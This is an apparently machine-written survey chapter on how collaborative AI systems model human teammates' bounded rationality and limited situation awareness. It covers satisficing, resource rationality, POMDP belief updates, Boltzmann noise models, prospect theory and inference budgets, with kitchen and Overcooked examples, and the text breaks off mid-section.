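# Modelling bounded rationality and limited situation awareness in human teammates

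## Limited reasoning, limited awareness and the tools for describing them

An AI system that shares a task with a person has to predict what that person will do next. A warehouse robot needs to do this when it hands over a part, as does a driving assistant when it decides whether to sound a warning. These predictions will often be wrong if the system simply assumes that people do whatever is best for the task, because people have little time, memory and computing power for any one choice and miss much of what happens around them. Designers therefore give the AI system (the collaborator) a *human model*, an internal account of how the human (the teammate) perceives, believes and chooses. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (Stefik, 2024) lists ten challenges for automated team players that Gary Klein and colleagues drew up in 2004. Modelling the task and the teammates is second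 on the list, after maintaining common ground, and predicting what teammates will do is third.

Suppose a robot and its human teammate share a kitchen, and a pot of soup is almost ready. The robot has moved the bowls from the left shelf to the right one, but the teammate heads for the left shelf. If the soup needs a bowl, that is the wrong shelf, and at least four things could explain why the teammate is heading there.

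The teammate may know where the bowls are but not have thought far enough ahead. The ladle hangs by the left shelf and is the next thing to fetch, but the teammate has not worked out that fetching it first will let the soup boil over. Telling the teammate that the bowls are on the right would not help. The robot would help more by bringing a bowl itself or mentioning how soon the soup will boil over.

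A teammate who goes to the left shelf after the robot has moved the soup bowls elsewhere may have seen the move ten minutes ago and forgotten it. The robot should then give a short reminder and suspect that the teammate has also forgotten other facts of the same age. If the teammate was facing the stove and never saw the move, the robot should report it, along with anything else that changed behind the teammate's back. The teammate may also have decided to make sandwiches instead and want the plates on the left shelf. In that case, the robot should revise its assumption about the goal and keep out of the way. If the robot always assumes the same explanation, it will either nag a teammate who has changed the menu or let the soup burn while a misinformed one looks for the bowls.

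People in teams often miss changes to their surroundings. Stefik describes two people cleaning adjacent rooms. Bob plugs in a vacuum cleaner and leaves to answer the phone. Steve notices it, unplugs it and takes it next door. Until Bob looks again, he has a *false belief* that the vacuum cleaner is still plugged in where he left it.

### Bounded rationality

Planning too few steps ahead and forgetting are both cases of *bounded rationality*. The term comes from Herbert Simon, who studied how people in organisations make decisions. Simon (2008), in *Rationality, bounded*, defined it as rational choice that takes into account the decision-maker's limits of both knowledge and computational capacity. By this definition, a person who never saw the bowls move is boundedly rational too. For a collaborator, it is more useful to restrict the term to limits of time, memory, attention and computation,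 and to treat what the person has perceived separately, because someone who is missing a fact needs different help from someone who has planned poorly. Simon (1986), in *Rationality in Psychology and Economics*, insisted on distinguishing the real world from both the actor's perception of it and the actor's reasoning about it.

Simon argued against an idealised "economic man", who knows the relevant facts, has stable preferences and can calculate which action is best. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* formalises this ideal with a set $A$ of possible actions, a payoff $V(s)$ for each outcome $s$, and a probability $P_a(s)$ that action $a$ leads to outcome $s$. Economic man picks the action with the largest expected payoff, $\sum_s P_a(s)V(s)$. Simon found no evidence that people make this calculation in complex choices. Chess suggests why they could hardly do so, since eight moves by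 each side allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations. Simon worked through two middle-game positions by a cruder method and needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

In the cruder method, the person considers only some of the actions in $A$, and payoffs take only two values, satisfactory or unsatisfactory, so the search can stop at the first action that leads to a satisfactory outcome. Someone selling a house, for example, may decide that 15,000 dollars is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon (1978) called this *satisficing* in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, and added that the standard rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. He also said that people fall short of omniscience because they do not know all the alternatives, are uncertain about outside events, and cannot calculate the consequences.

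One of Simon's earliest examples was the playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly in 1934–35. The two heads seemed to agree on the aims and not to be competing for power, yet they quarrelled continually over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. Neither could measure what more spending on maintenance or supervision would achieve, so each judged by a more immediate goal, a green space for one and supervised play for the other. An outsider could easily have concluded that they wanted different things. Limited reasoning can look like a difference in goals, which is one reason the wrong-shelf problem is hard.

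### Computational and resource rationality

Simon's theory explains how people manage with limited resources, but it doesn't predict which shortcut a person will take in a new situation. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) argues that infinitely many mental mechanisms fit a loose notion of bounded rationality. A collaborator that has to predict its teammate's next move needs a more precise theory.

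Computational rationality assumes that people do the best they can within their limits. In *Computational rationality*, Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) take this to mean seeking the decision with the highest expected utility after accounting for the time and resources the computation uses. Their example is a driver who sees a traffic jam ahead and has a few seconds to decide whether to take the last exit for several miles. The driver cannot consider every possible outcome, so must also decide how long to think. Further thought improves the choice by less and less, while the losses from delay keep growing. The driver should stop thinking when another moment would lose more through delay than it would gain through a better choice. That point comes sooner if delay becomes more harmful.

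Lieder and Griffiths call essentially the same principle *resource rationality* and write it as a choice among mental strategies:

$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})\mid h]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(t_h,\rho,\lambda)]\Big)$$

Here $h$ is a strategy such as "try the nearest shelf", $u$ is the utility of its outcome, $t_h$ is the time it takes, $\rho$ denotes the mental resources it uses, and $\lambda$ is the value of those resources elsewhere per unit of time. The model's predictions come from the term that accounts for time and mental resources. A teammate minding one pot can think three steps ahead, but with four pots on the stove, the resources used in each second of thought are worth more elsewhere, so a one-step plan may be the best one available. A collaborator with this human model would expect shorter-sighted moves as the kitchen gets busier, without needing a special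 rule for busy kitchens.

Simon objected to optimising the length of a search because it asks people to estimate what further searching would take and what it would gain, in a situation already too complex for them. Lieder and Griffiths reply that nobody has to solve this optimisation problem on the spot, because evolution, development and learning have already done most of the optimising and left people with simple rules. Satisficing can itself be optimal. Suppose someone wants to win at least five dollars and has seven gambles to choose from. If every payoff in the second gamble exceeds five dollars, taking it without reading the remaining five may be best if reading takes time or effort.

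Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to know how resource-rational people really are. In experiments on simple perceptual judgements, people gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires. Lieder and Griffiths's modelling method is to specify the problem, posit the available mental operations and the time and effort each takes, derive the best strategy, compare it with data, and then refine the assumptions. Refining them carries a risk, because a modeller who can keep adding demands on time and effort can make almost any behaviour look optimal. The real test is therefore whether the refined model predicts choices in new situations.

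### Situation awareness

A teammate who reasons perfectly will still walk to the wrong shelf after missing the robot's move. Such a teammate lacks what researchers who study pilots, air traffic controllers and other operators call *situation awareness*. The term refers to the human's awareness of the task, whereas AI safety researchers use almost the same term for an AI model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

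The psychologist and engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels. At level 1, perception, the teammate has seen that the bowls are on the right and that the pot is full. At level 2, comprehension, they understand that the soup is ready and needs a bowl. At level 3, projection, they expect that the soup will boil over in a minute and that the robot will be standing in front of the right-hand shelf by then. A person can succeed at one level and fail at the next, for instance by seeing the full pot without grasping that it is time to serve. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) names attention and working memory as critical limits on awareness. Limits on reasoning and awareness therefore overlap in practice, since a cook who is short of attention both notices less and plans less.

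The physician and aviation researcher Charles Billings took up a distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness in Garland and Endsley's (1995) conference volume, *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*. Ideal awareness matches the world exactly. Attainable awareness is the most that a perfect observer could extract from the available information, and actual awareness is what the person has. When actual awareness falls short of attainable awareness, the person has missed available information, and better displays or training may help. Paying more attention cannot close a gap between attainable and ideal awareness, such as the one created when a robot puts the bowls in a closed cupboard while its teammate is out of the room.

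Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure actual awareness. The experimenter runs the task in a simulator, freezes it at random moments, blanks the displays and asks the participant about the current situation on all three levels. The experimenter then scores each answer against the simulator's data instead of relying on participants' own opinions of how aware they are. When time is short, the experimenter draws the questions at random from a fixed set, because participants asked only about the most important things would learn where to look once the task resumes.

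The pauses might change the behaviour under study. In another chapter of Garland and Endsley, Endsley tested this with six experienced former fighter pilots, who each flew 15 simulated missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. In a third of the missions the pilots expected no pause, in another third they expected one that never came, and in the rest the simulator stopped once for two minutes. Neither the number of enemy aircraft shot down nor the pilots' own losses differed significantly between conditions (p = 0.86 and p = 0.22). A modest effect remains possible, because there were only six pilots and losses were slightly higher in the missions where the expected pause did not come. Researchers also dispute how well such questions capture awareness. A collaborator at work cannot use the technique, because nobody can freeze a motorway or a kitchen. It is more useful to designers,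 who can check in a simulator whether a human model's estimates of what people know are correct.

### Belief states and POMDPs

Designers formalise these ideas with the mathematics of sequential decisions. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The *action value*, $Q$, is the total reward the agent can expect from taking an action now and acting well afterwards. A perfect decision-maker always picks the action with the highest $Q$, whereas models of people often just give better actions a higher probability. A *belief state* is what the agent currently believes about the world, represented as a set of facts or as probabilities over possible states.

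The standard model of acting step by step without seeing the full state is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques for such problems from operations research into AI. A POMDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions and observations open to the agent, a rule $T$ for how actions change the state, a rule $O$ for how likely each observation is in each state, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The agent never sees the state itself. It revises its belief $b$ after each action $a$ and observation $o$:

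$$b_t(s')\;\propto\;O(o_t\mid s')\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a_{t-1})\,b_{t-1}(s)$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for anything that may have changed. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely. The sign $\propto$ means that a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the teammate is 90% sure that the bowls are on the left shelf. The teammate also knows that the robot tidies up, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it has just moved any bowls on the left to the right. The robot never moves them the other way. The updated probabilities are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the left and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 for the right. The teammate then hears a clink of crockery, apparently from the right. We can take the reliability of hearing from a puzzle in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, in which a listener outside two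 doors hears a tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side with probability 0.15. Multiplying each shelf's probability by the chance of hearing the clink from the right gives 0.72 × 0.15 = 0.108 for the left and 0.28 × 0.85 = 0.238 for the right. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.31 and 0.69, so the teammate turns right.

Either of two small changes can send the teammate to the wrong shelf without any mistake in reasoning. If the extractor fan drowns out the clink, the teammate's belief in the left shelf stays at 0.72. If the teammate hears the clink but doesn't know that the robot moves things, the two products are 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 and 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085, and the left shelf is still more probable, at 0.61.

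Each explanation for the walk now corresponds to a different part of the model. A short-sighted teammate has worked out $Q$ over too few steps, one who was facing the stove lacks an observation, and one who wants sandwiches has a different $R$. Forgetting is harder to represent, because the update keeps only the latest belief and has no stored memories that could decay. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, add this memory. Their simulated person keeps a record of past observations and actions, which becomes corrupted over time, and computes each belief from the whole remembered record. When an old memory changes, the current belief changes too, and the person then acts sensibly on a false belief. Their example is someone who looks for a mislaid phone in seemingly irrelevant places. An assistant that can estimate the person's memory could give a hint when that is enough,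 and tell the person what to do when memory has decayed too far. Zhu and colleagues tested this only with simulated users.

A collaborator has to keep two belief states, its own and its estimate of the teammate's. In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, Kolb and Feigh (2024) derive the second from the first. They take what the robot believes about the kitchen, keep only what lies within the person's field of view, and use that to update the estimate of the person's beliefs. The robot's mistakes therefore carry over into the estimate. In one scene, the person sets a plate on a counter out of the robot's sight. The robot still believes the person is holding the plate, and it estimates that the person believes this too. Kolb and Feigh represent beliefs through objects and their properties because a POMDP over whole states becomes unmanageable in complex scenes.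 Twenty objects that can each be in ten places already make $10^{20}$ states.

### The cooking game Overcooked-AI

Much of the research on human models also takes place in a simulated kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, as a task in which coordination is difficult. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, leave the soup to cook for 20 time steps, transfer it to a dish and deliver it, which earns both of them 20 points. They repeat this as often as they can before time runs out. At each step a cook can move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact" with whatever is in front, for example to place an onion on a counter.

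The game has five layouts. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks easily collide, and in Coordination Ring they must coordinate their movement between opposite corners. Asymmetric Advantages places each cook closer to a different part of the work. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can complete a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the central counter is a better but less obvious strategy than carrying them around it.

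A faulty model of the human does more harm when players share a score than when they compete, because an opponent's mistakes help the AI player. Carroll and colleagues draw a small competitive game tree in which an AI player that expects perfect play counts on 3 points and gets 7 when the human errs. In their cooperative tree, the AI player heads for a branch worth 8, but the human takes the wrong turn and both end up with 1, the worst result on the tree. They also describe how this can happen in the kitchen. The human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the collaborator faces a pot that still needs an onion. Given the layout, the best plan is for the human to turn round and add the onion while the collaborator delivers the soup, but the human is visibly going for a dish. A collaborator that expects the human to follow the best plan keeps heading for a dish too, and nobody fills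 the pot.

Both players in the original game can see the whole kitchen, so a person can miss a change only through inattention. Kolb and Feigh altered the game to limit each player's view to a 90-degree cone, a half circle or a full circle of limited radius. The human players in their study saw a half circle in front of them, but could always see the floor plan, the appliances and the other cook. Kolb and Feigh stopped the game every 30 seconds, in the style of SAGAT, to ask two multiple-choice questions about perception or comprehension. They did not ask about projection.

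## Treating human error as random noise

In Carroll and colleagues' kitchen example, nobody fills the pot because the collaborator expects the human to follow the best plan. Designers usually correct this by assuming that people tend to choose the better option but sometimes make random mistakes. This model of the human has one adjustable number.

### The Boltzmann model

If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$, the model gives that action the probability

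$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))}$$

The exponential makes better actions more likely, and dividing by the sum over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to one. The *inverse temperature*, $\beta$, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Roboticists call someone who chooses this way *Boltzmann-rational* or *noisily rational*, and economists call the formula a *logit quantal response*.

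Suppose the teammate can take a bowl from the right shelf, which is worth 10 points, or from the left shelf, which is worth 8. With two options, only the difference in value matters, so the probability of going right is $1/(1+e^{-2\beta})$, which is 50% at $\beta=0$, 73% at $\beta=0.5$ and 98% at $\beta=2$. If the left shelf were worth only 2 points, the teammate would go right 98% of the time even at $\beta=0.5$, so in this model mistakes that lose more points are rarer. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten, so designers cannot reuse a value of $\beta$ in a task with a different scoring system.

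*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) attributes the model's popularity in robotics to its simplicity. The model also needs very little data. A designer who knows the task's reward function can compute $Q$ and predict behaviour in a new kitchen without recording anyone in it.

A collaborator can also use the formula to infer a teammate's goal from their actions. Suppose a teammate who wants sandwiches values the left shelf at 10 and the right at 8, and the collaborator thinks soup and sandwiches equally likely. At $\beta=0.5$, the teammate has a 73% chance of stepping left if they want sandwiches and a 27% chance if they want soup, so after seeing a step left, the collaborator puts sandwiches at 73%. At $\beta=2$, the same step would raise that to 98%. The choice of $\beta$ therefore also determines how much a single move changes the collaborator's belief about the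 goal.

### Why errors do not average out

The formula does not depend on the person's earlier actions. At $\beta=0.5$ the teammate goes to the wrong shelf with probability 0.27 each time, so the chance of ten errors in a row is $0.27^{10}$, or about two in a million. After watching all ten, the collaborator would still assign probability 0.73 to the right shelf on the eleventh attempt.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show that this also holds for long sequences of actions. The usual version of the model gives each sequence a probability that rises with its total reward. One fixed policy produces exactly those probabilities, so once the current state is known, earlier actions add no information about the next action. Their example is a commuter who can take route A, B or C to work, where B is the shortest. Even after the commuter has taken A four days running,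 the model confidently predicts B on the fifth.

People repeat mistakes. *Overcooked* players whom Laidlaw and Dragan examined returned to the same state several times within one game and took the same poor action each time. *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat* describes a similar pattern that Humphreys and colleagues found in memory for words. Speakers who know a word but cannot produce it get stuck on the same word again more often than chance would predict. Some words are harder than others, but Humphreys and colleagues argue that speakers also learn the error, since the effect changes with how long they are left to struggle for the word. A human model may need to represent both the situations in which most people make mistakes and the habits of the individual.

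### Estimating β during the interaction

A robot can at least detect that its predictions are failing. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) planned the flight of a small quadcopter through a room where a person was walking. The robot assumed that the person was taking the most direct route to a known spot, so any step that lengthened the walk had a lower $Q$. Someone who sensibly steps around spilled coffee looks irrational to a robot that does not know about the spill. They therefore interpreted $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its model of the person.

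The robot keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of about ten candidate values. After it observes the person's action $u_t$ in position $x_t$, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta)\;\propto\;P(u_t\mid x_t;\beta)\,b_t(\beta)$$

If the robot considers only two candidate values, 0.5 and 2, and starts with even odds, averaging over them gives a probability of 86% that the teammate will choose the 10-point shelf. The teammate then goes to the 8-point shelf, which had a probability of 27% under the low value and less than 2% under the high one. That choice raises the probability of the low value to 94% and lowers the probability that the teammate will choose the 10-point shelf next time to 75%.

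The robot uses these updated probabilities to compute where the walking person may be at each future moment. It then adds up the probability that they will be close enough for a collision, allowing for how far the quadcopter may drift from its planned path, and rejects any point where the total exceeds 1%. When the person takes an unexpected step, the predicted positions spread over more of the room, so the robot leaves more space. Confidence must also be able to recover, so between observations the robot moves its probabilities for $\beta$ slightly back towards equal. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) does this by mixing a small fraction of the initial belief back in at every step.

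Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation with a quadcopter, comparing the adaptive method with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When the person walked straight to a known goal, all three methods performed about equally well. When the person had to avoid a coffee spill unknown to the robot, the adaptive quadcopter almost always kept a safe distance, while those using fixed values came closer to the person and arrived later. When the person headed for a goal missing from the robot's list, distances were similar, but the adaptive quadcopter was several seconds faster. Because the walks were recorded, the people could not react to the simulated quadcopter. Fisac and colleagues also flew a small quadcopter around a person as a demonstration. Their planner scores a path by its single riskiest moment, which understates the risk of the whole path, and relies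 on constant replanning to compensate.

Lowering $\beta$ makes a prediction less certain but never reverses the ranking of the options. The model cannot give the 8-point shelf a probability above 50%, however often the teammate goes there. A vague prediction is enough for a quadcopter that only has to keep clear of the person, but a collaborator that has to have the right item ready must predict which shelf the teammate will go to next.

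### A reliability level for each situation

People may also be more reliable in some situations than in others. Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork*, using a grid game with a worker and a fetcher. The worker walks to one of several stations, and the fetcher has to bring that station's tool without being told which station it is. The fetcher assumed that the worker always took a shortest path, and waited whenever no single move suited all the stations the worker might still be heading for.

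The data came from an earlier online experiment in which 45 people played the worker on 16 boards, making 720 runs. For every square $s$, Hanina and colleagues computed $R(s)$, the share of visits on which the worker's next move lay on a shortest path to the goal. They then converted it into a separate inverse temperature for that square:

$$\beta_s\;\propto\;\frac{1}{|\log(R(s)+\epsilon)|}-\frac{1}{|\log\epsilon|},\qquad \epsilon=10^{-5}$$

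Workers visited 399 of the 870 squares on all the boards. In 237 of the visited squares (about 60%), they moved optimally nearly every time. In roughly 30%, the share of optimal moves was between 0.5 and 0.9, and in 40 squares it was 0.1 or less. Most of those 40 squares were visited only once, so they are weak evidence that the squares themselves were confusing.

Where everyone went wrong, the conversion sets $\beta_s$ to zero, which represents random movement rather than a consistent mistake. If people split evenly between the only two possible moves on a square, $\beta_s$ should also be zero under the Boltzmann formula, but the conversion gives about 1.4. Hanina and colleagues presented the results as preliminary and had not yet built a fetcher that used the fitted values. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) also replaces the constant with a function of the state, $\beta(s)$.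 This lets a designer mark places where people tend to make mistakes, but the model still makes the same prediction for two people in the same place, even if their habits differ.

### Putting the noise on whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to suppose that the person makes one noisy choice of policy and then sticks to it. Their *Boltzmann policy distribution* gives each policy $\pi$ a probability that rises with its expected total reward $J(\pi)$:

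$$p(\pi)\;\propto\;\exp(\beta\,J(\pi))$$

Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two kinds of teammate, one who goes to the 10-point shelf nine times out of ten and one who goes to the 8-point shelf just as often. Their average rewards per trip are 9.8 and 8.2. At $\beta=0.5$, a stranger has a 69% chance of being the first kind and a 31% chance of being the second, so the chance that their first trip is to the worse shelf is 35%. If it is, the chance that they are the second kind rises to 80%, and the chance that their next trip will also be to the worse shelf rises to 74%. After four such trips, the chance of another reaches 90%. The chance of a stranger's first ten trips all being to the worse shelf is about 11%, compared with two in a million under the ordinary model.

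A real task has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the state and a list of 1,000 random numbers and outputs action probabilities. Each list stands for a different policy. Training rewards policies for scoring well and for differing from one another. The method assumes from the start that people tend to do the same thing whenever they are in the same state. None of this requires human data if the designer knows the reward. To make predictions during play, Laidlaw and Dragan sample 50,000 policies, run each through the game, and train a second network to predict a player's next action from everything the player has done so far.

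They tested these predictions on recordings of people playing games of about three minutes together in three *Overcooked* layouts. Neither the ordinary Boltzmann model nor an AI trained by self-play predicted people's actions better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to copy recorded human play and so needs many recordings from the same layout.

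That comparison makes the ordinary Boltzmann model look worse than it is. Most actions in the recordings were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing, so a model could score well just by predicting "stay". Even a version of the method without reward information did well this way. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed the "stay" actions, the Boltzmann model improved but was still less accurate than the other two, and the version without reward information did badly. The policy distribution was slightly less accurate than behaviour cloning on the remaining actions. It therefore kept an advantage over independent noise, but a smaller one than in the headline result.

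It is less clear whether better prediction makes a better partner. Laidlaw and Dragan trained collaborators against each human model and tested them with a network that copied held-out human play, not with real people. Collaborators trained with the policy distribution outscored those trained with the Boltzmann model on all three layouts. Giving a collaborator a memory of its partner's earlier actions made little difference, even though memory should let it adapt to the partner's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that collaborators with memory may just be hard to train.

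The method also does not identify why an error persists, because a fixed habit, a short planning horizon and the faulty memory that Zhu and colleagues model can all produce the same repeated mistake. Before the method has data on a person's actions, the policy distribution still favours the better option, so its first predictions will be wrong for any mistake that most people make.

### Choices under risk

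People make mistakes of that kind in risky choices. When offered either a certain 100 dollars or an 80% chance of 130 dollars, they tend to take the certain money, although the gamble is worth 104 dollars on average. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing the gamble is always at least 50%. Kwon and colleagues replaced expected reward with *cumulative prospect theory*, a description of risky choice by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. It assumes that people distort both the size of a reward and its probability.

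The value function turns a reward $R$ into its felt value:

$$v(R)=\begin{cases}R^{\alpha} & R\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-R)^{\alpha'} & R<0\end{cases}$$

The exponents lie between 0 and 1. Below 1, they make the difference between 100 and 130 dollars feel smaller than the difference between 0 and 30. If $\lambda$ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains of the same size. The probability of a gain passes through a weighting function:

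$$w^{+}(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

A function of the same form, with its own parameter $\delta$, weights the probabilities of losses. When the parameters for gains and losses are below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. For an action with several possible gains, the model ranks them from best to worst and sets each gain's decision weight to the amount by which that gain raises the weighted cumulative probability. It then multiplies each outcome's felt value by its decision weight, adds up the results, and uses the total in place of $Q$ in the Boltzmann formula.

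Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\alpha=0.88$ and $\gamma=0.61$ from laboratory gambles. With these parameters, the certain 100 dollars has a felt value of 57.5. The 130 dollars has a felt value of 72.5, but its 80% chance counts as only 61%, so the gamble comes to 44 and the model predicts the safe choice.

Kwon and colleagues first tried the model on 30 people recruited online. Each imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would mean a 500-dollar ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for a late return. The light had either a 95% or a 5% chance of turning red. Most people stopped in every condition, including the 5% ones, where driving on was the better choice. Both models fitted the 95% cases equally well, but only the risk-aware one fitted the 5% cases. When one option was far better, people chose it 93% of the time, so the bias mattered mainly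 in close decisions.

In the second task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. In an online study with 50 people, Kwon and colleagues found that 84% chose the stable tower. They scored each model by the logarithm of the gap between predicted and actual choices, where lower is better. The risk-aware model scored −8.7. The noise model scored −1.3, about the same as a coin toss would.

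These scores overstate the case for prospect theory. Kwon and colleagues tested both models on the choices used to fit them, which favours the model with more parameters. The standard parameter values also predict the wrong choice. They treat the 20% chance of success as 26%, which gives the unstable tower a value of 15.7, compared with 14.0 for the stable one. The theory can match what people did only with other values, such as a lower $\alpha$. Kwon and colleagues ran a better check in a maze game with 17 players, fitting each player's parameters on one maze and testing them on another. They reported that the risk-aware model was again more accurate.

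The strongest evidence for a designer comes from the study in which people worked with the arm. Ten people practised ten times and then built one tower with each version of the robot. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noise-model robot predicted the unstable one and often reached for the same cup as the person. One participant complained that "it tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab". With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance, both significant at the 5% level. They also felt the work was more efficient, but their preference for that robot fell just short of significance. The test was small, with ten people and one scored tower per robot, and the robot needed the points and the chance of collapse beforehand.

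People do not always choose the safer option. *How Much Risk are Humans Willing to Take When Interacting With Robots?*, a UC San Diego study presented in 2024, describes an online game in which players chose a path through a grocery store where some shoppers had COVID-19. The shortest path passed the most sick people, but players were rewarded for speed and took more risk than they had said they would. The researchers also chose prospect theory for programming robots. A collaborator that always assumed people are cautious would have misjudged these players.

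### Why researchers still use the noise model

The original formula remains in use because it is fast and because suitable data are lacking. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) extend Fisac and colleagues' approach to robots moving among several people. They note that large neural predictors need training data, can be too slow to run in real time, and are hard to justify in safety-critical settings because nobody can inspect how they reach their predictions. Their method needs only the person's past positions and a list of possible goals. It estimates $\beta$ and the goal together, so it can respond when someone stops to check a phone. It simulates many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor and produces 125 predictions a second, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent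 method on an ordinary processor. The team demonstrated it with a real robot among several people.

Other work uses the formula as one part of a larger system. In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot that also helps, so the robot has to guess the person's target from their commands. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) calls the Boltzmann model "widely used" for this task and scores each command by its progress towards the target minus the effort it takes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the model as the bottom layer of a longer chain of reasoning, which stays manageable because the formula is simple. The robot first models a noisily rational person working alone, then a simple robot that learns from that person, then a person who chooses actions to teach the simple robot. It bases its own help on its model of this teacher.

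Several papers keep the formula but change what the noise applies to. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes modelling a person as following a habitual policy with some probability and otherwise making a Boltzmann choice, which allows for persistent behaviour if the designer knows the habit. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) gives each goal several policies and averages their predictions, so that an unusual route does not rule out a goal. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot shows a person two movements and asks which is better. Each feature of the movement has its own $\beta$, and a value of zero means the person ignored that feature when answering.

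The same formula also underlies much of the training of language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two answers, and a reward model learns scores that make their preferences likely. The probability that someone prefers the first answer is the two-option Boltzmann formula with the scores in place of $Q$. Developers usually fix $\beta$, which treats every comparison as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower it for comparisons that probably reflect a known bias, such as judging "bank teller and active feminist" more probable than "bank teller". A language model estimates the probability $D$ that the preference is biased, and the method sets

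$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(\theta-D))}$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold and $k$ the steepness of the change. With $\theta=0.5$ and $k=10$, an estimate of 0.2 gives a $\beta$ of 0.95 and an estimate of 0.8 gives 0.05. When $\beta$ is near zero, every possible set of scores predicts close to an even split, so the comparison has almost no influence on the reward model. Because $D$ depends on the answer the person chose, a sound judgement on a tricky question keeps its full weight.

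Horter and colleagues trained language models on data in which the biased answer was marked as preferred, usually in three out of four cases. These models chose unbiased answers more often than models trained with a fixed $\beta$, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The preferences were simulated from two sets of test questions, so the result does not yet cover the mixture of biases, carelessness and honest disagreement in real human feedback.

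## Inferring how far a person plans and what they remember

In the Boltzmann model, mistakes are rarer when they lose more points, but the difficulty of finding the right answer makes no difference. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. The person goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find, but settles for the blue star when the route takes more searching to find. The stars' values and the length of the best route are the same in both mazes, so the Boltzmann model has to predict the same behaviour in both.

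Designers can instead build the limit into the model of the person's reasoning, as a planner that stops early or a memory that loses information. The modelled person's mistakes then result from that limit. The collaborator watches the teammate to estimate how far they plan or how fast they forget.

### Planning depth as a hidden number

In the kitchen, a teammate who doesn't foresee that the soup will boil over may fetch the ladle first. Suppose a teammate who plans one step ahead does this 90% of the time, while one who plans three steps ahead foresees the spill and does so only 10% of the time. If the collaborator initially considers both kinds equally likely, seeing the teammate fetch the ladle first once raises the probability that they plan only one step ahead to 90%. The probability that the teammate will make the same mistake next time is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

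Now suppose the pot will boil over on the next step. Both kinds of teammate can foresee that and save the soup 90% of the time, so the collaborator expects a mistake only 10% of the time. With the noise model, the collaborator could explain the trip for the ladle only by lowering $\beta$. It would then expect more mistakes in both situations, and equally many in each if the same points were at stake.

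Jacob and colleagues call the hidden stopping point an *inference budget*. Each person or group $i$ has a probability $p(k\mid\eta_i)$ of using budget $k$, where $\eta_i$ stands for the numbers that describe that group. If $\pi_k(a\mid s;R)$ is the probability that a planner with reward $R$ chooses action $a$ after $k$ units of computation, then

$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_k p(k\mid\eta_i)\,\pi_k(a\mid s;R)$$

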